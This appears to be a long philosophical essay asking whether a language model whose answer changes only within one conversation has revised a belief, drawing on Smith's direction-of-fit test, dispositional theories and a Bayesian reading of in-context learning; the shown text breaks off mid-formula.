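# Does a language model revise a belief when only its context changes?

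## The question and the machinery behind it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, after which it tends to give particular answers to particular questions. Some of those answers are wrong, and others go out of date. When a user shows the model evidence against one of them, it often gives a new answer for the rest of that conversation and the old answer in the next. Many philosophers treat beliefs as the states of mind that ought to change when they don't fit the facts. It is unclear whether a model whose answer changes for only one conversation has revised a belief, or whether the belief, if it has one, stayed the same.

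In an invented case, a developer trains a model while a person, A, directs a research institute. A user asks who the director is, and the model answers "A". The user pastes in an official notice that A has stepped down and B has taken over, then asks again, and the model answers "B". When the user asks it to draft letters to the director, it addresses them to B. The next morning the user asks the same question in a new conversation without the notice, and the model answers "A".

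Suppose the probability of the answer "A" is 0.95 at the start, 0.05 once the notice is in the conversation, and 0.95 again the next morning. These figures, like the director, are invented. A probability of 0.95 means that the model would answer "A" in about 95 of every 100 conversations that open with this question.

Real models behave in roughly this way, though less consistently. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) asked 31 models questions about capital cities, placing a false statement about the same capital before each question. When they replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated it, every model became more likely to answer from the passage, by a median of 0.19. Larger models kept to the memorised answer more often. In one model, Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question alone changed the share of memorised answers by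 95 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports steadier behaviour, with four of five models following a single contradicting source in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. It also cites earlier work in which an unrelated passage before the question displaced the trained answer more than 60 per cent of the time. A changed answer alone is therefore only a weak sign that a model has responded to evidence. In the director case, we avoid this problem by stipulating that the notice is official and relevant and that the letters follow it.

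### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and puts these through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies them by are called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes a weight as the number that controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output is useful. After training, they stay the same in every conversation. The weights of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, take up 140 gigabytes, according to Singh (2026) in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

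A forward pass is one run of the input through the model's weights. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, so a 200-token letter takes about 200 passes.

In a forward pass, a language model can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The largest windows it lists hold a million tokens. The input for each new message contains the whole conversation so far, so when the user asks for a letter to the director, the model processes the notice again, along with the first question and both answers. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text when the window fills up, so an early notice can disappear before the conversation ends.

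A little notation makes the structure plain. Let W stand for the weights, q for the question and n for the conversation that contains the notice. Then:

- P_W("A" given q) = 0.95
- P_W("A" given n and q) = 0.05

The subscript is the same in both lines. The model computes a single function, and the results differ because the inputs differ. A reset is the start of a new conversation without the earlier text. After a reset, the input is q alone, so the first line applies again. The model is running the same calculation on the same question, not relapsing or slowly forgetting.

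### How the notice gets into the answer

The step that lets one token affect another is attention. In each layer of the network, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) puts their roles intuitively: the query stands for the information a token is looking for, the key for what it offers, and the value for the content it contributes. The standard formula is

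attention(q) = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the current token's query, not the user's question as before. K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens so far, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product q Kᵀ gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values with those weights. In the director case, roughly, the tokens at the end of the question have queries that score highly against the keys of the notice, so the values computed from B's name make up much of the output.

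The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Singh gives the cache's size for Llama-3-70B. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, so every token adds 327,680 bytes. A 300-token notice would add about 98 megabytes to the cache and leave the 140 gigabytes of weights unchanged.

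The cache does, in a sense, record that B is the director, but the software can rebuild everything in it from the text and the weights. If a provider deletes the cache overnight and keeps the transcript, the user can continue the conversation the next day as before. If the provider deletes the transcript as well, the model goes back to its earlier answer.

Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. The term goes back to Brown and colleagues (2020). *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition, in which a model receives an instruction or a few worked examples of a task and then completes further instances by predicting what comes next. The term is also used more widely for any change in a model's answers that text in the context window causes while the weights stay the same. The director case fits only this wider use, because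 a notice about a new director is neither an instruction nor a worked example. A narrower label for what happened to "A" is context-bound revision, since evidence in the window produced a new answer that lasted only while the text was there.

### Why nothing reaches the weights

In training, a program compares the model's output with a target, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights. Ordinary use consists only of forward passes, which read the weights without changing them. Transformer points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change them either. Providers do revise their models, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as done centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each exchange with a user. If the developer trains a new version on text that names B, that version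 will tend to answer "B" to the bare question in every conversation.

There are practical reasons for the separation. Training on something new tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds an institutional reason. A released model accumulates test results, safety reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply only to one exact set of weights. The same paper proposes a way for a released model to keep learning in its weights, so fixed weights are current practice rather than a necessary feature of language models.

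Opinions differ on how much this matters for what models can do. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say that current models still can't learn as humans do. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives the optimists' reply that a model might not need new weights to learn a job if its window could hold six months of work. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares the present situation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. The comparison fits the reset better than the conversation itself, because the model can still read the notice word for word while it is in the window. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, which keeps the text available for longer without changing the weights.

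### Belief, fit and storage

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) stresses that this doesn't require deliberate thought. People believe that they have heads, or that a mug is on the desk, without thinking about it. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so a mismatch is a fault in the belief, whereas a desire is about how the person wants the world to be, so a mismatch doesn't mean the person has made an error.

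Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the usual illustration of how beliefs differ from wishes. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. A member of the institute's staff who reads the notice ought to stop believing that A is the director, but she can go on wishing that A were. Michael Smith turned this contrast into a test, on which a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise.

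A second distinction is between occurrent and stored beliefs. In the Stanford entry's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about ties. His belief is occurrent, or in use, when the thought comes to mind. The rest of the time it is only stored, which is also called standing or dispositional. On a common view, the stored belief is a representation in memory that becomes occurrent when he retrieves it.

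Stored beliefs and beliefs in use do not quite correspond to a model's weights and its context window, because information in the window can also behave like a stored belief. Suppose the user pastes in the notice, spends twenty messages on the catering for a conference, and only then asks who should give the welcome speech. The model names B. During the messages about catering, the information about B was in the window, unused but available, as a stored belief would be.

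Philosophers also disagree about whether stored and occurrent beliefs both exist. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that there are no stored beliefs if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it. The Stanford entry raises the opposite possibility, that there are no occurrent beliefs, because a passing thought may not qualify as a belief if beliefs are just patterns of dispositions. Anyone who says that a model's real beliefs must lie in its weights is already assuming a disputed view about where beliefs can be.

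### The two answers

Whether a language model has beliefs at all is a separate dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief notes that much of the older literature granted beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on strongly dispositional theories, or in a borrowed sense, and that language models now challenge that assumption. The question about the director arises for anyone who allows that a model might have beliefs and wants to know what revising one would take.

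One answer is that the model revised a belief when it read the notice. According to the same encyclopedia, most theorists expect beliefs to respond to evidence and to guide action. The change from "A" to "B" meets both expectations. The notice caused it, and it then determined the address on the letters and the name in the welcome speech, although nobody told the model to use B's name there. On this account, the later reset doesn't alter the fact that the model revised a belief the day before.

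The rival answer is based on weight-level dispositions, the tendencies to answer or act that the weights give the model before any context arrives. The model's weight-level tendency towards "A" was 0.95 both before and after the notice. The notice produced a context-level disposition, a tendency that depends on the text of this conversation. If a belief is something the model brings to a conversation, then its belief about the director did not change, and only a change in the weights would have revised it.

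Those who say the belief changed have to account for everyone else using the model at the time. Servers process many conversations in one batch, and Singh describes how they read the weights once for the whole batch while keeping a separate cache for each conversation. In a single step, the same chip can produce "B" for the user with the notice and "A" for a stranger who has just asked the same question. Those who look only at the weights have to account for the second line of the notation above. Even before the user typed anything, the weights were such that the model would very probably stop answering "A" if given such a notice. This readiness to switch is as much a disposition of the weights as the tendency to say "A", and the weights alone do not settle which of the two should count as the model's belief about the director.

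In people, the two kinds of change usually happen together, so ordinary talk about belief is little help in separating them. Reading the notice changes both the letter the member of staff writes that afternoon and the name she gives a caller the following week. We can say "she changed her mind" without specifying which change we mean, because both happened.

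## What the dispositional criterion asks of a belief

Michael Smith devised his test while defending a view that goes back to David Hume, that a belief alone never moves anyone to act and a desire must always play a part. He made the argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and in 2024 he still thought Hume was right. For the argument, he needed an account of how beliefs differ from desires, and earlier accounts relied on what ought to happen. Anscombe's detective, for example, ought to correct his record when it doesn't match the shopping. Mark Platts, in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), wrote that beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. Platts did not endorse this picture, and he suspected that every desire has some belief in it.

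Smith's version, from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, drops the "should" and describes how beliefs and desires behave. Let p stand for any claim, such as "A is the director", and not-p for its denial. A belief that p "tends to go out of existence" when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p "tends to endure" in the same circumstances and disposes its holder to bring p about. Smith offered this as a rough statement of one difference among several.

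### The parts of the test

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, distinguish the background state, which is the belief or desire being tested, from the introduced state, which is the perception that may eliminate it. The test also involves a tendency and the background state's ceasing to exist. The director case must include something that corresponds to each of these four parts.

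The background state could be the model's weight-level disposition to answer "A" or its disposition to answer "A" in the user's conversation. Both have a strength of 0.95 before the notice arrives. Smith's wording doesn't decide between them, because it identifies a state by its behaviour and leaves its location open. Only the disposition within the conversation gives way when the notice arrives. The weight-level disposition endures in the presence of contrary evidence, which beliefs tend not to do, so it fails the test if it is taken to be the model's real belief.

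A defender of weight-level beliefs could argue that the contrary perception for such a belief is a training text. But the model would then perceive nothing while people are using it, and its beliefs would respond to evidence only when the developer retrained it.

Failing the test would not make the weight-level disposition a desire. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points out that Smith's account combines three tendencies: to desist when a contrary perception arises, to persist despite one, and to dispose the holder to act to make p true. A belief has the first, and a desire has the other two. The weight-level disposition persists, but it doesn't lead the model to work for A's return to office, so on this account it is neither a belief nor a desire.

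If the test is to cover beliefs about appointments, dates and everything else that people learn from one another, "contrary perception" has to include reading and being told. The human member of staff can't see that A is no longer the director. She learns it by reading a notice and trusting it. A contrary perception is harder to identify for a model, because it has no senses, but the fact that its evidence came as text is no reason to exclude the model.

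Sobel and Copp explain that the test mentions perception because beliefs don't reliably disappear when the facts contradict them. The believer has to take in the facts first. Likewise, the model's answers don't change until a user puts the notice into the context window. The introduced state is therefore the model's processing of the notice, including the keys and values it computes from the tokens. It is doubtful that this processing counts as perception, but it does let the contrary information affect the answer.

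It also has to be the content of the notice that drives out the old answer. A change caused by an unrelated passage wouldn't meet the test. Let m stand for a conversation identical to n, except that the notice, of the same length and from the same office, announces new parking arrangements. The test then requires two things:

- P_W("A" given n and q) is low
- P_W("A" given m and q) stays close to 0.95

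A model that meets only the first condition has lost its answer through distraction.

The word "tends" allows for exceptions. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a functional role in Smith's sense is a bundle of dispositions, and dispositions are clearly related to statements about what someone would do if something happened, but probably aren't the same thing. A fragile cup can survive a fall. Similarly, a model can tend to give up "A" even if it still answers "A" in 5 of 100 conversations containing the notice.

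This tendency is the model's readiness to switch, which its weights give it before any notice arrives. A member of staff also has this kind of readiness, and reading the notice need not alter it. So the fact that the weights stay the same is no objection to calling the change a revision. A revision requires the background state to change, but not the readiness to give that state up.

The last part, going out of existence, sounds more final than a drop from 0.95 to 0.05. Smith wrote as if a state were either there or not, but people also say that someone no longer believes a thing when she still gives it a small chance of being true. A separate question is whether the notice removes the disposition to answer "A" or only masks it, meaning that the disposition remains but its display is blocked.

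### Two ways for an answer to disappear

In the director case, the model stops answering "A" when the notice arrives, and stops answering "B" overnight, when the conversation is reset. Only the first change is a response to evidence. The new conversation lacks the text that supported "B", but nothing in it suggests that B is not the director. Similarly, if the member of staff read the notice and then lost all memory of the day in an accident, she wouldn't have changed her mind back. Smith's test concerns what happens to a belief in the presence of a contrary perception, and there is no such perception at the reset.

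So "B" could still have been a belief, even though it disappeared so easily. The test is to paste a second notice into the same conversation, correcting the first and naming C as the new director. If the model now answers "C", its disposition to answer "B" has itself responded to evidence.

A goal set in the prompt shows why the reset can't separate beliefs from desires. Suppose the user asks the model to persuade B to open a conference. The model drafts an invitation, and the user pastes in a reply from B's office declining it. The model now has evidence that B won't open the conference, but it keeps the goal and drafts a more persuasive letter. The goal behaves like a desire by Smith's test. But it disappears in a new conversation, just as the answer "B" does.

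After a language model's context is reset, the answers it learned in training are still available, and so are its trained aims, such as keeping exchanges civil.

| State | When contrary evidence enters the conversation | After a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "B", from the notice | Gives way to a notice naming C | Gone |
| Goal of persuading B to open the conference, from the user | Endures, and the model writes again | Gone |
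| Answer "A", from training | Gives way for that conversation | Present |
| Aim of keeping exchanges civil, from training | Endures when the user becomes rude | Present |

The middle column shows whether a state behaves like a belief or a desire, and the last column shows whether it came from the context window or from training. We can learn where a state came from by checking whether it persists after the context is reset, but this doesn't settle whether it is a belief.

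Smith's wording also doesn't specify how long the new answer must last, or even require a new answer. After reading a garbled notice, the member of staff might stop believing that A is the director without forming a belief about who is. Her old belief would still have gone out of existence in the presence of contrary evidence.

Under Smith's test, a state can count as a belief without a long history of exposure to contrary evidence, because "tends" describes a disposition, and a disposition doesn't need a history. A cup that breaks an hour after leaving the kiln was fragile for that hour. A state must last long enough for contrary evidence to reach it, and "B" lasts through twenty messages about catering. Possible encounters with evidence count as well as actual ones, and a researcher can easily arrange them with a model by running the same conversation a hundred times and ending each run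 with a different correction. There may be other reasons for holding that a belief must outlast a conversation, but they would be additions to Smith's test.

### Does the test work for people?

Smith wrote of "a perception that not p" in his 1987 paper and changed this to a perception "with the content that not p" in his 1994 book. The new wording avoids circularity. Saying that a driver perceives that the road is wet normally implies that she believes it is wet, so under the older wording the test would use belief to explain belief. Lloyd Humberstone's article *Direction of Fit* (1992) records a clarification that Smith made in correspondence. As Frost reports it, Smith meant how things appear to someone, whether or not they are that way.

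Sobel and Copp argue that this only replaces one problem with another. On a hot day, a dry road often looks wet to an experienced driver. She has a perception with the content that there is water on the road, but no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. An appearance makes a person give up a belief only if she takes the appearance to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate seems to be another belief. They also consider an appearance that the person counts as evidence, but judging something to be evidence is a belief too.

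Their last attempt doesn't specify what kind of state is introduced, so any state with the content that not-p will do. The test then wrongly counts some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris can displace an intention to go, and settled contentment with not having seen Paris can displace the desire to see it.

The director case has its own version of the hot road. Suppose the pasted notice appears under the heading "Chapter One", as part of a novel. A capable model should still answer "A" when the user asks about the real institute, and the natural explanation is that it doesn't take the notice to be genuine. Replacing that explanation with a description of the model's outputs, in which the probability of "A" is low after an official notice and high after the same words in a novel, may not avoid the circularity. A dispositional theory might well count this pattern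 as a belief about which sources to trust, and it would then still be explaining one belief by appeal to another.

How much the circularity matters depends on what the test is used for. It is a serious fault in an argument that tries to prove from scratch that language models have beliefs. It matters less if we already allow that a model may have beliefs and want to know whether a particular one changed. Humberstone had his own worry about the appeal to perception, but it wasn't that the analysis was circular, since he thought Smith clearly wasn't offering an analysis of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith presented his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is.

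Humberstone's own proposal explains direction of fit by a second, higher-order attitude. A person who believes p also intends not to believe it if it is false, and a person who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it. With B for believing, W for wanting and a stroke for "given that", the two conditions are:

- belief: Intend(not-Bp / not-p)
- desire: Intend(p / Wp)

Frost objects that people can feel alienated from a desire and have no intention of satisfying it. Intentions also have the same direction of fit as desires, so the account presupposes part of what it should explain. Gregory raises a problem for Humberstone similar to a standard objection to Smith in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012).

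Humberstone's account would require the model to have something like an intention to drop "A" if A is not the director. A prompt instruction to correct any mistakes might supply that intention for a single conversation, and training for accuracy might supply it for every conversation. But we would first have to show that either amounts to an intention, which looks no easier than showing that the model has a belief.

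A different objection is that real beliefs and desires often don't behave as the criterion requires. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain even though he sees enormous black clouds and admits that it looks like rain. Jim lets no appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be odd to conclude that Fred and Jim only wish these things were true. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win when she sees them losing. Frost adds the example of someone whose desire that a car be red now fades once they see that it isn't.

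Smith had suggested that a desire might appear as a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with the desired outcome as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that this doesn't help with Sue, because she wants her team to beat its opponents in a contest, and no lottery can award that. The word "tends" helps a little more, since it allows for some stubborn believers, but it doesn't help with Jim, who has no tendency at all to give up his arithmetical beliefs.

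These examples weaken the test for language models in both directions. A trained answer that resists contrary text, as some memorised capitals did in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, may still be a belief. Something that yields to evidence may also be a goal rather than a belief. If the user pastes in the news that someone else has already opened the conference, the model will probably drop its goal of persuading B to do it. The change from "A" to "B" is therefore some evidence of a revised belief, but not proof. The letters addressed to B add to the evidence.

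Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by again explaining direction of fit in terms of "should". Gregory argues for such a normative account. Nick Zangwill, whom Sobel and Copp discuss, holds that a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make that state rational. On a normative account, the stubborn Fred still has a belief, but it is irrational.

On such an account, answering "A" is a different kind of mistake in each conversation. If the model went on answering "A" after reading the notice, it would be wrong and would also be ignoring evidence in its context window. When it answers "A" the next morning, it is wrong but ignores no evidence, like a colleague who never saw the notice. Sobel and Copp doubt that norms can explain what a belief is, because a state is subject to the norms of belief only if it is already a belief. If they are right, we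 can say which answer the model ought to give without settling whether that answer expresses a belief.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Smith's broader answer, in the notes to *The Moral Problem*, was that belief and desire differ in their whole packages of dispositions. Frost observes that this abandons the simple contrast between two opposite directions of fit. Sobel and Copp also expect a successful account, if there is one, to involve many of a state's roles, including its role in inference. Several philosophers have defined belief by such a package of dispositions.

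According to Robert Stalnaker (1984), a person believes p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her what she wants in a world where p and her other beliefs are true. For Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990), an agent believes something if she is disposed to act as if it were so, given her desires, needs and surroundings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such views narrow dispositionalism because these definitions make no mention of conscious experience.

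Suppose the aim is to get a letter to the director. After reading the notice, the model addresses the letter to B, which would achieve the aim if B were the director but not if A still were. If the aim counts as a desire, then by Stalnaker's definition the model now believes that B is the director. The definition applies to the dispositions the model has at a given time, regardless of how long it has had them or how it acquired them.

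The rival answer fits the definition too. A model with these weights is disposed to write to A whenever it gets no notice. Someone who treats the bare question as the normal circumstance for judging its dispositions will conclude that it believes A is the director. Marcus's mention of surroundings doesn't settle how to classify the notice. If the notice is part of the surroundings in which the model acts, the same disposition is operating in a new situation. If it is part of what the model has learned about those surroundings, the model has a new belief.

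Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply narrow dispositionalism to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of plans and observations. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues (2023), who placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose written goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans. In such an agent, the best candidate for a belief that p is a sentence in its memory file that states p.

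That proposal matters for the director case because the memory file influences the agent's behaviour as text fed to a language model. If a stored sentence can be a belief on these terms, it is hard to see why a notice that guides the model's answers and letters should be disqualified merely for being text. However, the agent's program keeps the file and supplies relevant entries later, while the chat program doesn't carry the notice into later conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on agents partly because a language model by itself can't form lasting memories.

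Schwitzgebel gives a more demanding account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He includes behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions, the last being dispositions to have conscious experiences. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste on seeing him in a pair, and feel revulsion at the sight. Someone who has the whole pattern across a wide range of situations has the belief, and someone with only part of it is an in-between case. A language model without any experiences could therefore be an in-between believer at most. This limit applies equally to "A" and "B", so it doesn't support the view that only the weights can hold beliefs.

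To leave consciousness aside, Schwitzgebel defines a thinner state that he calls belief*, with an asterisk. A model believes* p if it meets roughly these conditions:

- it consistently affirms p when someone asks
- it often makes use of p where p is relevant
- it rarely denies p or claims not to know
- it commonly draws the important conclusions that follow from p and its other beliefs*
- these dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against p appears

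The exception in the last condition covers only one of the two disappearances. "A" disappeared because of new evidence, so its loss is no reason to deny that the model believed* that A was the director. "B" disappeared without any new evidence, so whether the model believed* that B was the director depends on how long the dispositions have to remain stable. It did if stability within the conversation is enough, but not if they have to remain stable from one conversation to the next. "Relatively stable" could mean either, since the condition sets no period.

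In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models were generally still too inconsistent to meet the conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave muddled answers about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He found models much more consistent on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. His test of one model is weak evidence about newer ones, but it doesn't affect his advice that, in borderline cases, an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

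In the director case, the user wants to predict the next letter, and "it thinks B is the director" works well for that. The developer wants to know whether the next version needs newer training data, and for that "it thinks A is the director" is more useful. Anyone who insists that only the developer has found the model's real belief needs a reason to give its answer to the bare question more weight than its answer in the conversation with the notice. On Schwitzgebel's view, it isn't enough that the answer "A" comes from the weights, because that is a fact about the model's inner architecture, which matters only through the dispositions it supports.

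## Revision in context as inference from fixed weights

None of the model's weights change when it reads the notice. One could argue that the model therefore hasn't learned anything, because updating on evidence means being changed by it and the model is its weights. On this view, "B" is only what an unchanged program outputs for a longer input.

Some critics of attributing beliefs to machines make a similar argument. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote the writer Cal Newport, who objects that ChatGPT keeps no persistent state, has no memory of past conversations and applies the same rules to every word it produces. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that having any beliefs about the world requires an ability "to update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". He denies that a bare language model has this ability, because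 the model only predicts which words are likely to come next and has nothing outside the text to check them against.

Shanahan describes two imaginary systems that would come closer, and in both the weights change. One regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its language model to keep the predictions accurate. The other checks its statements about a picture, perhaps by asking a person, and retrains the model to avoid making false ones. He contrasts the second system with most picture-reading systems of the time, which relied on "frozen models".

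Shanahan's main objection to using the word "belief" for a simple chatbot is that it can't go and look at the world, rather than that its weights are frozen. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was asking when the word is appropriate, not making a metaphysical claim that such systems lack beliefs. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like one in which someone walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full of water, and then speaks and acts accordingly. He thinks it fits better as systems gain cameras, tools for fetching web pages, and bodies, none of which requires the weights to change during use.

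Cappelen and Dever give two answers to Shanahan's condition. The first is that many people are dogmatic or biased and don't update as they should, but still have beliefs. This answer is not very strong, since Shanahan asks for the ability to update, and a dogmatic person may have that ability without using it. The second is that ChatGPT does update. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked one at random. It was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero.

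Cappelen and Dever answer the complaint that the program was only given more text by saying that being told things is a way of encountering facts. Other people's writing connects the model to the world, much as sense organs connect a person to it. This reasonably answers the worry about contact with the world, but it doesn't address the frozen weights, which were the same before and after the word "small". The marble case also differs from the director case because its starting probability came from the conversation, whereas the model's confidence in "A" came from training.

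### One fixed rule and a new piece of evidence

Bayesian accounts of belief treat a degree of belief as a probability and learning as conditioning, which means replacing the probability of a claim with its probability given the evidence. On this view, the weights supply the prior and the rule for using evidence, and the context window supplies the evidence.

Suppose A and B are the only people who could be the director. Let A now stand for the claim that A is the director, B for the claim that B is, and E for the appearance of the notice in the conversation. The figures are again invented:

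- P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.05
- P(E given A) = 0.002, which allows for forgeries and mistakes
- P(E given B) = 0.722

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(A given E) = (0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.722) = 0.0019 / 0.0380 = 0.05

The odds were 19 to 1 in favour of A and are now 19 to 1 against, because the notice is 361 times as likely if B has the post as if A does. The exact wording of any notice is very improbable whoever the director is, but only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the update. Dividing both by a million would leave the posterior for A at 0.05.

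Now consider what has changed in a reasoner who does this. Write P* for her probabilities after she has learned E. Her new probability for A is P*(A) = P(A given E) = 0.05. Since she is now certain of E, her new conditional probability is

P*(A given E) = P*(A and E) / P*(E) = 0.05 / 1 = 0.05

So P(A) fell from 0.95 to 0.05, while P(A given E) stayed at 0.05, because conditioning on E never changes the probability of A given E. An ideal Bayesian can keep one fixed set of conditional probabilities all her life. Her beliefs at any time follow from those probabilities and the evidence she has so far, and it would be strange to deny that she learns as the evidence grows.

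The language model has the same structure, since its probabilities of answering "A" with and without the notice also stay fixed. Fixed weights therefore allow updating, just as fixed conditional probabilities do. The frozen-weights argument is wrong because it leaves the evidence out of the model's state.

Bayes' rule applies wherever the evidence is kept. The human reader stores it in her brain, whereas the model has it only in a text. Researchers can, however, calculate an implicit weight patch, a change of weights that would have the same effect on the output as the notice.

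### Where the comparison fails

A Bayesian uses the posterior from one update as the prior for the next. The model follows this pattern within a conversation, since a second notice joins the first in the context window and the answer depends on both. The pattern does not continue after the context is reset.

Suppose that the next day a newspaper mentions "Director B", which is ten times as likely if B has the post as if A does. The staff member who read the notice starts from odds of 1 to 19 for A and moves to 1 to 190, a probability of about 0.005. In a new conversation that contains only the newspaper item, the model starts again from odds of 19 to 1 for A and moves to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.66, so it will still usually answer "A".

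0.66 is the right posterior given only the newspaper item and this prior. But the notice is gone, and conditioning cannot remove evidence, because once the probability of E reaches 1 it stays there. The Bayesian account therefore covers the change from "A" to "B" but not the change back.

The worked example also fits Bayes' rule too easily to be strong support for inference. Any fall from 0.95 to 0.05 obeys the rule if the evidence is 361 times as likely when the belief is false as when it is true, and nothing here measures that ratio independently. A crude program that switched to the other name whenever the word "notice" appeared would fit the rule just as well. Stronger support would have to come from the pattern of a model's answers across many cases, with different amounts and kinds of evidence.

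### The origin of the Bayesian reading

The Bayesian reading of in-context learning goes back to a 2021 paper by Xie, Liang and colleagues, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain how a model trained only to predict text can pick up a task from a few examples. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", even though nobody trained it specifically to learn from such lists.

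Their explanation starts from the training text. A document usually keeps to one pattern, which they call a latent concept, "latent" because the text doesn't state it. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out from the early sentences which pattern the later ones will follow. The same skill then works on a prompt. In their formula,

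p(output given prompt) = ∫ p(output given concept, prompt) p(concept given prompt) d(concept)

The integral averages the predictions under each concept, weighting each by the concept's posterior probability given the prompt. More examples concentrate the posterior on one concept. If each example is twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples favour the right one by 1,024 to 1.

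But a prompt of this kind doesn't look much like the training text, since biographies seldom go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. They also show, under further assumptions, that longer examples reduce the error even when that condition fails. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training.

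They tested the idea on an artificial data set called GINC. Its 1,000 training documents came from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step). The researchers trained small networks on these documents, about ten million tokens in total, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or moved from token to token at random, so the documents needed both variety and a hidden pattern to infer.

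GINC shows that in-context learning can arise in this way, but it can't show that a large model trained on ordinary text works the same way inside. One result is also hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account. Putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, whereas a reasoner who took the examples to be independent would ignore their order.

In the last of their tests, which matters most for the director case, in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The text used to train the invented model may never have mentioned B, in which case the model would have no existing concept "B is the director" for the notice to select. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could reach beyond its training concepts if it had learned general operations such as copying. It might have learned that documents that announce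 an appointment at the start go on to use the new name, whatever that name is. This would explain the answer "B", but it would be knowledge about documents rather than about who the director is.

### Do the answers follow Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, imagining unseen results should leave one's prediction the same on average.

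Take a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses, and suppose that every possible bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. If the reasoner imagines one further toss, a head would raise her prediction to 0.6 and a tail would lower it to 0.4. She expects each half the time, so the average is still 0.5. In general, with Z₁ to Zₙ as the results so far, the property requires that for every k

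P(Zₙ₊₁ = z given Z₁ … Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z given Z₁ … Zₙ)

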